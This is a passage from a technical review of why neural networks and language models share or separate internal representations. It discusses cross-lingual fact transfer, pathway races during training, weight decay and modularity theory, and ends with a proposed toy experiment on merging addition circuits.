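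The successful models seem to have represented the two languages together from the start, so nothing merged. The unsuccessful models represented them separately and mostly continued to do so. In BLOOM, by contrast, neurons became shared after an apparently language-specific stage. However, a concept like "earthquake" appears in a great many sentences in BLOOM's training data, while each invented fact appears in only a few templates. The matching names and answers also connected the two languages in the small models from the first training step.

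### Conditions for a shared representation

Blum and colleagues identify two properties that make a model more likely to keep languages separate. A language is informative if knowing a sentence's language helps the model predict the answer. It is extractable if the model can easily recognize it.

Suppose two languages each state the same number of birthplaces, but Bern is the birthplace 12 times in the first and 4 times in the second. Before a model has learned where anyone was born, it can lower its loss by predicting Bern three times as often in the first language. In real text, Spanish writers likewise mention Spanish cities more often than German writers do.

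To test informativeness, Blum and colleagues made two versions of a dataset by adding the same new facts to each. In one, they placed the facts so that each answer became equally common in both languages. In the other, they put each fact in the language that already used its answer more, which made the imbalance worse. Cross-language accuracy was consistently lowest in the unbalanced version. Balancing the answers improved recall even when no facts were parallel, so parallel text may help partly because it makes the languages' answers more alike.

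One model answered every cross-language question about years but not every one about cities. There were 100 cities but only 20 birth years and 30 death years, so each year appeared more often than each city and was probably split more evenly between the languages. This may explain the difference. Blum and colleagues don't give this explanation, but they could test it by using 100 years and 20 cities.

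To test extractability, they replaced whole-word tokens with single characters, so that the model needed several tokens to recognize the language. Transfer improved when all the text was lowercase. When they put one language's templates in capitals, each letter again revealed the language, and transfer got worse. Adding templates also helped when no single token revealed the language, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

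Gaber and colleagues found that making tokens reveal less about their language isn't enough to make real languages share facts. They replaced Arabic words with English ones, using either a correct dictionary or a shuffled one, and kept the Arabic word order. With the correct dictionary, reading a fact in one language was worth 12.6% as much, on average, as reading it in the other. With the shuffled dictionary it was worth 3.0%, and when Arabic was only spelled in Latin letters it was worth nothing measurable. Hiding the language may have been enough for the invented languages because they already had names and answers in common.

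Blum and colleagues found that four open language models answered more consistently between English and another language when the two languages shared more tokens. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. But when the researchers grouped questions by the language in which the fact originated, token overlap explained almost none of the variation for Japanese and Chinese.

### Similar sentences, shared facts and lower loss

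Researchers use "transfer" for several results that need not occur together, as the models in *Alignment without Transfer* show particularly well. The study trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters each, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Each model's vocabulary had 64,000 tokens, but some vocabularies covered 419 languages, which left few tokens for each language.

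The study measured alignment by how often a sentence's nearest match was its true translation. For English and German, this share first reached 90% at layer 13 with the 419-language vocabulary and at layer 10 with a vocabulary made for those two languages. The more focused vocabularies therefore led the model to match meanings in earlier layers.

The study measured transfer by comparing each two-language model with a single-language model trained on the same amount of text in the language being tested. Adding English helped French most, made little difference to German, and slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese. The choice of vocabulary changed the average effect by less than one percentage point.

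But the study also reports that more focused vocabularies led the two languages to share more of the neurons that store facts. To test this, it found the 100 neurons that mattered most for a fact in the source language $s$, and another 100 for the same fact in the target language $t$. It then ablated each set while the model answered in the target language:

$$\mathrm{CTR}_{s\to t}=\frac{d_{\text{cross}}-b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}}-b_{\text{own}}}$$

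$d_{\text{cross}}$ is the damage from ablating the source-language neurons, and $d_{\text{own}}$ is the damage from ablating the target-language ones. The two $b$ terms are baselines that measure the damage from ablating neurons selected for a different fact. Subtracting them removes the effect of neurons that help recall facts in general. If $d_{\text{cross}}$ is 1.0, $d_{\text{own}}$ is 2.0, and both baselines are 0.4, the ratio is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375.

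So "without transfer" refers to the average loss on ordinary text, which can hide changes in how many facts the languages share. The ablation is good evidence that the languages share neurons in a finished model, but it can't show whether those neurons were shared from the start.

Gaber and colleagues found the opposite combination when they added invented facts to English and Arabic text. Their 360-million-parameter model predicted each language slightly better than a model trained only on that language's half of the data. But for learning a fact in one language, reading it in the other was worth only 0.9% as much as reading it in the same language. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a 7-billion-parameter model. Extra training to make the activations of matching passages more alike raised the smaller English–Arabic model's figure only to 2.5%.

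These percentages are low, but a large model may be trained on the same fact many times. If the 5.9% rate held at every level of exposure, 1,000 exposures to a fact in Arabic would have the same effect as 59 in English, which could be enough to learn it. A model could therefore recall popular facts in both languages but rarer ones in only one.

### Concepts and facts in larger models

Other multilingual models also have partly shared representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) summarizes a growing number of studies that find both shared and language-specific components.

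*When Meanings Meet* (2026) tests causally whether languages share concepts in EuroLLM, a multilingual model with many public checkpoints. It takes activations from a prompt about one concept, such as a mill, and inserts them while the model translates a different word into French. If the model gives the French word for "mill", the activations carried the concept without fixing the output language. How well a language fits this shared concept space depends on how much of the training data is in that language.

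A model can also begin translating by copying words, which works only when both languages spell a word the same way. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) traced word translation in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on nine languages, and found one mechanism that copied words and others that translated words spelled differently. Translating names correctly early in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has merged two vocabularies.

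Facts are harder to share than the meanings of common words. Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, built a test from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. For example, a question based on a German article might ask which country AFN Bremerhaven was in, and the model has to answer it in the other 11 languages without searching the web. According to Google Research's *ECLeKTic* announcement, Gemini 2.0 did best of eight models. Of the questions it answered correctly in the original language, it answered 65.0% correctly in the others.

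The training data may include a fact in another language even when that language's Wikipedia has no article about it, so the test may overstate transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reduces this problem by removing Persian text about the people or things in question before further training. The model's transfer score from English was 39.9%, while the study estimated that it would score 26.0% without any transfer. The model could therefore access some, but not most, of the English facts in Persian.

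A model that answers a question wrongly in Hindi may still know the fact. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that approaching a question through other languages improved transfer on ECLeKTic by up to 21%. However, if the model has to go through another language to recall the fact, its Hindi and source-language representations aren't fully shared.

### Has the gap narrowed?

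The gap between languages has narrowed for reasoning, but not clearly for facts. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, compared 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They began with a problem in how researchers usually measure progress, which is by the gap in percentage points. Suppose an old model answers 50% of questions correctly in English and 40% in Hindi, and a new one answers 90% and 72%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 18, although both models do 80% as well in Hindi as in English.

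Their hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score is designed to separate better transfer from better overall accuracy. They ask each question ten times in each language and fit a line through zero to the results:

$$\mathrm{HAT}=\frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of correct answers to question $i$ in the source language, and $t_i$ is the average share in the other languages. A score of 1 means the model does equally well in the source language and the others. On ECLeKTic, the larger of two GPT-OSS models answered 25.4% of the translated questions correctly and the smaller one 18.0%. Both had a HAT score of about 0.82, so the larger model had learned more facts but was no better at transferring them.

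On school mathematics problems, the median HAT score rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93. These figures somewhat favour the newer group, because the method could place a newer model with the older ones if it fitted better there, as happened with Claude Opus 4.7 on the multiple-choice test. Bajpai and colleagues report that the improvement remains when they split the models strictly by release date, but they can't rule out that newer models had seen the test questions in training.

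ECLeKTic showed no comparable shift. It was also the only one of the three tests where script mattered, with scores averaging 79% between languages that share a script and 62% between those that don't. *LiveCLKTBench*, a test built from recent facts, found that larger models transfer more, but the gains shrink as models grow. Bajpai and colleagues published their comparison in June 2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

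Some individual models did improve on ECLeKTic when they could reason before answering. Gemini models often wrote 15% to 20% more reasoning for questions outside the source language. Bajpai and colleagues didn't see them translate whole questions into English first, but the extra reasoning could still help a model find a fact it had stored in another language. Its score would then rise even if the two languages shared no more neurons than before.

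## Explanations of why components separate or merge

Trained models use largely separate neurons for grammar and arithmetic, but they can also learn two copies of English, even though one set of components could handle both. An explanation has to cover both the useful separation and the wasteful duplication. Interference between computations is one explanation for why components separate. Three other explanations address why components are shared: a race between pathways during training, mechanisms that recur in the data, and limits on a model's weights.

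### Interference

Han and colleagues give the example of a model predicting a word near the end of a detective novel. It may have to narrow down the suspects, infer their motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window, all while following the grammar. If these computations used the same neurons, each would add noise to the others. A training update that improved one computation could also make another worse.

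The damage from training is easy to write down. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B. A small training step of size $\eta$ on task A changes the loss on task B by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B$$

If the gradients for tasks A and B point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and a training step on A makes B worse. If the tasks depend on different neurons, the dot product over those neurons' weights is zero, so training on either task can't affect the other through those weights.

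But two tasks can share a neuron without interfering. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and task A's values always lie along the direction (1, 1) while task B's always lie along (1, −1). Training on A changes the neuron's input weights only along (1, 1), which leaves its response to B's inputs unchanged. Avoiding interference is therefore a reason for computations to use separate directions, but it doesn't explain why those directions line up with neurons.

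Some of Han and colleagues' results fit the argument about noise, though they didn't test it. Language accompanies every kind of reasoning, so it should suffer most from sharing neurons, and it does overlap least with the other domains. But physical and social reasoning appear to share more neurons than any other two domains, even though stories about people constantly require both. Only the argument about training explains why computations that rarely occur together would separate. The argument about noise doesn't, because the same neuron could help with arithmetic in one text and moral judgement in another.

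Training two small models on the same pair of tasks could test whether noise between simultaneous computations contributes to separation. Each passage would require both tasks in the first model's training data, but only one in the second's. If the noise matters, the tasks should share fewer neurons in the first model.

### A race between pathways

Different tasks can also need the same computation, and then a shared pathway learns faster than separate ones. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied this in simplified networks that have no activation functions, only gates that switch pathways on or off for each input. Their network has $M$ groups of input neurons and $M$ groups of output neurons, which they call domains. A task takes an item from one input domain and produces the matching answer in one output domain, so there are $M^2$ possible routes. All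 the routes can run through the same middle layer, or each can have its own pathway. Both arrangements can reach zero training error, but training from small random weights leads to the shared one.

A very small network shows why. Take a path with two weights in a row, $u$ and $v$, so that it multiplies its input by $a = uv$. The correct multiplier is 1. If the weights start out equal and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$, gradient descent gives

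$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(1-a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. A weak path learns slowly because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Starting from $a = 0.01$, the path reaches half strength at

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2}\ln 99 \approx 2.30\,\tau$$

If a path serves two tasks that both need this multiplication, it receives both gradients, so the 2 in the equation becomes a 4 and the path reaches half strength at 1.15τ. At that time, a path that serves only one task has a strength of 0.09.

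In a network with both kinds of path, they compete to remove the same error. Let each task's output depend on the sum of a shared path with strength $s$ and a private path with strength $d$. Both stop growing when $s + d = 1$. Because the shared path receives two gradients, its logarithm grows twice as fast, and

$$\frac{s}{s_0} = \left(\frac{d}{d_0}\right)^2$$

where $s_0$ and $d_0$ are the starting strengths. If both are 0.01, the shared path ends at 0.90 and the private paths at 0.10.

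In Saxe and colleagues' larger networks, the advantage of sharing a layer grows with the number of routes through it. With ten input and ten output domains, a middle layer shared by all 100 routes has a learning rate 100 times that of a layer serving one route. The networks reliably learned to share the layer once each input domain was trained with about 40% of the output domains, and could then handle routes they had not been trained on. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with handwritten digits (10,000 routes) and photographs (1,600 routes).

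The race also depends on small starting weights. With large ones, Saxe and colleagues' networks still learned every trained route, but they kept a separate representation for each input domain and failed on the untrained routes. Similarly, in the two-path example, the shared path ends at 0.73 if both paths start at 0.1, but at 0.99 if both start at 0.0001.

### When no pathway is shared at the start

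So far, the shared path has started at the same strength as the private ones. In two copied vocabularies, however, the two versions of "cats" start as unrelated vectors, so a neuron that responds to one responds to the other only by chance. The private paths therefore start stronger than the shared one. The table shows how strong the shared path becomes if the private paths start at 0.01.

| Starting strength of the shared path | Final strength, two tasks | Final strength, four tasks |
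|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two tasks, the private paths dominate if the shared path starts weak enough. With four, the shared path can overcome the same disadvantage because it receives a gradient from each task. Similarly, in Howe and Wingate's experiments, several remedies began to work only with six or eight copies. But without a remedy, even eight copies gained little, which the example can explain only if the shared path started with almost no strength. The copies did share when their starting embeddings were identical, which would have made the shared path stronger from the start.

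Saxe and colleagues' input domains also began with unrelated random weights, but came to share a representation. This may be because each input domain had to produce answers in several output domains, so different inputs often led to the same outputs. By contrast, a passage in a copied vocabulary is followed only by tokens from that vocabulary. With eight copies, this trains only one in eight of the routes from an input vocabulary to an output vocabulary, far below 40%. Documents that mix the vocabularies train the missing routes, and they did produce sharing in Gaber and colleagues' experiments.

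This comparison is loose because Saxe and colleagues set the gates themselves. Their theory doesn't explain how a network learns which neurons to use for which input, and that is a large part of the question in a Transformer.

The race also does not explain how two working modules could merge. It determines which path grows while the network is still making errors. Once private paths have removed the error, no gradient is left to strengthen the shared one. Language models always have some error left, so some gradient remains, but the theory mainly predicts modules that were shared from the start. If BLOOM really did represent languages separately before sharing representations between them, something else probably contributed to the merging.

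### Mechanisms that recur in the data

Computer programs are a clear case of one mechanism in many forms, since a programmer can write the same function in Python, Java or Haskell. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, argue that such data favours storing the function once. Suppose a model needs 10 dimensions to represent the function and 5 for the details of each language. With 20 languages, a model that stores the function separately for each needs 20 × 15 = 300 dimensions, while one that stores it once needs 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 and can predict the text equally well.

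Christensen and colleagues first looked for where large models store their plan for a program. Each prompt described a function and ended with a fixed instruction about formatting. After the model had processed the whole prompt, they blocked its attention to the description, so the code had to come from activations at the fixed ending. They tried this on 26 models with 31 functions in ten languages, and the best coding models still solved many of the problems.

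They then edited those activations in the three models that had done best: two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B. They also tested RWKV-7, which carries information forward in a recurrent memory, and an older Pythia model with little training on code, as a control. Let $\bar Z(f,\lambda)$ be the average activations at the fixed ending for function $f$ in language $\lambda$. An edit that changes "sum the digits" into "multiply the digits" is

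$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{\lambda'}\left[\bar Z(\text{product},\lambda')-\bar Z(\text{sum},\lambda')\right]$$

If the model represents the function in the same way in every language, an edit calculated without any Java prompts should still work on a Java prompt. Christensen and colleagues used such edits in three ways:

1. They replaced the function a prompt asked for with another one.
2. They supplied a function to a prompt that named only a language.
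3. They supplied both a function and a language, using two separate edits, to a prompt that named neither.

An edit succeeded if the resulting program was in the right language and passed six tests. Edits calculated from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits from the same language. The function and language edits worked well together, but adding a third edit, for iteration or recursion, made success much less likely. Pythia showed no comparable effect.

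These results come from only four functions of a number's digits: their sum, their product, the sum of their squares, and the count of even digits. An edit that swaps one operation for another in these programs might not work for a graph search. The descriptions also used the same wording for every programming language, which Christensen and colleagues say probably helped. The edit could have carried the English phrase "product of the digits" rather than an abstract computation.

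Another experiment avoids this problem by giving the model a program instead of a description. Christensen and colleagues saved the activations at the fixed ending after the model had read the program, inserted them into a prompt that lacked the program, and asked for code in a different language. They used only activations that had been enough to reproduce the function when the model couldn't look back at the program. Depending on the model, 93% to 100% of these transfers produced a correct program. When they asked for the original language instead, the Gemma and Qwen models reproduced the original program exactly in only 1 of 120 attempts, so these models hadn't simply stored its text. RWKV-7 did so in 35 of 40, so its memory may contain something much closer to a copy.

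The separation between function and language isn't perfect. When an edit for iteration came from Haskell, one Gemma model wrote Java in a style closer to Haskell's. Averaging over several programs could also remove part of a function. One invented function adds 1 to each digit before summing them. Most of the individual programs transferred correctly, but their average made the larger Gemma model write an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages.

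After fine-tuning on nine Python examples of an invented function, the capable models could also write it in several other programming languages, while Pythia could write it only in Python. Invented facts transferred much less well between natural languages in Gaber and colleagues' experiments, although those models had to learn the languages at the same time as the facts.

### A toy version of the programming data

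Christensen and colleagues also trained small Transformers on artificial data to see whether recurring mechanisms are enough to produce sharing. The data has three functions and eight languages. Each function generates the symbols 0, 1 and 2 according to its own rule. In one function, every third symbol is usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. Each language represents a symbol with a token common to all eight languages four-fifths of the time, and otherwise with one of its own. The models saw only the tokens and learned to predict the next one.

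Edits that supplied both a function and a language succeeded 99% of the time in a model whose attention heads could attend only seven tokens back, but only 9% of the time in a model that could attend to the whole context. Both models predicted the text almost perfectly. When Christensen and colleagues gave the second model a correct prompt and then blocked its attention to the description, it passed only 8% of the tests, so the information was not where they made the edits. The model may still have a shared representation somewhere else.

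One proposed explanation is that the model benefits from storing a function once, because the same function recurs in many languages during training. Some test prompts left the function or the language ambiguous, but only to test the edits.

The toy experiment doesn't isolate recurrence as the cause. The languages share most of their tokens, which gives the model a common pathway from the first step. The model may also have had too little room for separate copies. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a shared representation needs about 20 dimensions and separate ones about 200. The residual stream has only 64, so separate representations would have had to overlap. Training a wider model on languages with no tokens in common would show whether recurrence is enough by itself.

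The copied vocabularies suggest that recurrence alone isn't enough, because everything recurs in every copy and the models still mostly failed to share. Christensen and colleagues also caution that their results don't prove this kind of data caused the representations in the large models.

### Limited capacity and weight decay

Two copies of a mechanism take up neurons that the model could use for other computations. They also have a larger sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalizes. In the two-path example, a path of strength 1 has two weights of 1, so its squared weights add up to 2. The total is 4 for two private paths and 2 for one shared path.

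Unlike the race, this pressure continues after the errors have gone, so it could merge two modules that already work. If decay shrinks each weight at a rate $\lambda/\tau$, the relation between the two kinds of path becomes

$$\frac{s}{s_0}=\left(\frac{d}{d_0}\right)^2 e^{2\lambda t/\tau}$$

The last factor keeps growing for as long as training continues. In one case in the table, the shared path started at 0.000001 and ended at 0.01. With weight decay of $\lambda = 0.01$, the private paths in that case still reach half strength after about 2.3τ, but the shared path then slowly replaces them, reaching half strength after about 270τ. The two modules merge over 100 times more slowly than they formed, and the loss hardly changes during the merge. Even with weight decay, a shared path that starts at exactly zero never grows.

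The evidence from real training is mixed. In Howe and Wingate's experiments, changing only the weight decay made almost no difference, except that translation pairs helped at a lower number of copies. Merging may have been too slow to finish during those runs, or the shared pathways may have been too weak.

Limited capacity alone doesn't seem to produce merging either, since the copies in Howe and Wingate's small models apparently competed for weights but didn't merge. A shortage of capacity makes duplication hurt performance more, but it doesn't give training a way to merge the copies. It can also force unrelated tasks to use the same neurons, so high overlap in a small model may be due to crowding rather than a common mechanism. If learning something new in one task improves the other, a common mechanism is the better explanation.

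### Exact conditions in a simplified network

The interference argument doesn't explain why separate computations would line up with separate neurons. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, give an exact answer for a simple linear network. The network receives several numbers, called sources, and has to reconstruct them from its neurons' activity, which can't be negative. Among the networks that can do this, they look for the one that minimizes the average squared activity plus $\lambda$ times the squared weights. They call that network modular if every neuron depends on only one source.

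Each neuron needs a constant added to its activity to keep it from falling below zero, and a larger constant incurs a larger penalty. Given two sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, a modular network has one neuron for each. A mixed network could instead have one neuron for $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and another for $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, and its weights would have the same total size as the modular network's. The table compares the average squared activity on two small datasets.

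| Values of $(s_1, s_2)$ in the data | Modular | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first dataset, both sources can reach their lowest values at the same time, so a neuron that adds them needs a large constant. In the second, one source is always 0 when the other is extreme, so mixed neurons can use smaller constants than modular ones.

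The general condition covers any number of sources. Let $\bar s_j$ be source $j$ minus its average, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best network is modular if, for every set of weights $w$ that aren't all zero or confined to a single source,

$$\left(\min_i w\cdot\bar s^{(i)}\right)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}w_jw_k\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle>\sum_j\left(w_j\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)}\right)^2$$

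where $i$ runs over the data points and the angle brackets denote an average. If the left side is smaller for any $w$, at least some neurons mix sources. One consequence is that the network is modular whenever every combination of extreme values occurs in the data, even if the sources are strongly correlated. Removing a single data point can be enough to turn a modular solution into a mixed one.

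The condition doesn't include $\lambda$, the strength of the weight penalty, so weight decay doesn't affect whether neurons in this network specialize; the activity penalty determines that. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the exact conditions to networks that receive mixtures of the sources instead of the sources themselves, and shows that the weight penalty can then make an otherwise modular network mix the sources, or do the reverse.

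The 2024 study found the same broad pattern in networks with activation functions. One network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Removing combinations in which both values were extreme from the training data reduced modularity much more than making the values equally dependent while keeping those combinations. But the network separated the two values only when training penalized activity and weights and kept activity from going negative.

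That limits how far the result applies to Transformers. Language-model training normally includes weight decay but no penalty on activity, and the gated neurons in many recent models can have negative activations. Dorrell and colleagues' sources are also simple quantities, while a module for arithmetic handles many related problems. Their theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not reach. For these reasons, we can't use the numerical condition to predict the modules in a language model.

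Missing combinations might still matter in Transformer language models. Christensen and colleagues' artificial data would be good for testing this because it pairs every function with every language. Researchers could remove some of these pairs and see whether neurons begin to mix function with language. They could then compare the results with those from a version of the data that keeps every pair but makes some rare.

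### Two sums learned apart, then together

A proposal by the blogger algon33 would let researchers watch two copies of a mechanism form and then give them a reason to merge. A network would learn to add pairs of numbers,

$$(a,d)+(b,e)=(a+b \bmod c,\; d+e \bmod c)$$

where "mod $c$" means that the sums wrap around after $c-1$. At first, the training data would contain only problems in which one position is always zero, such as $(a,0)+(b,0)$ or $(0,d)+(0,e)$. The network might learn one circuit for addition or two copies of it. Later, the data would contain problems with numbers in both positions. The two copies might then merge, one might replace the other, or a new and more general circuit might form.

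The four explanations make different predictions, which depend on the experimental setup. The race favours a single circuit from the start if both positions use the same tokens for numbers, but two circuits are more likely if each position has its own tokens. Those two circuits might then solve the combined problems with little further training, so the race would not cause them to merge. If recurrence in the data is enough by itself, a single circuit should form whether or not the positions share tokens. Weight decay should merge two circuits slowly, and faster when researchers increase it.

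Interference between the two sums depends on where the network has to produce the answers. A Transformer uses the same weights at every token, so one circuit could calculate the first sum at one token and the second sum at the next. If the network has to produce both answers at the same token, a shared circuit would have to carry both sums in the same neurons at once, so the interference explanation predicts that the circuits will stay separate.

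As with English and French questions about capitals, researchers could tell fusion from takeover by ablating the neurons that each sum needed before training on the combined problems began. If a new circuit has replaced both, ablating either set should no longer affect the answers. A second network that continues training on only the separate problems would show how much the neurons change when nothing pushes them to merge.
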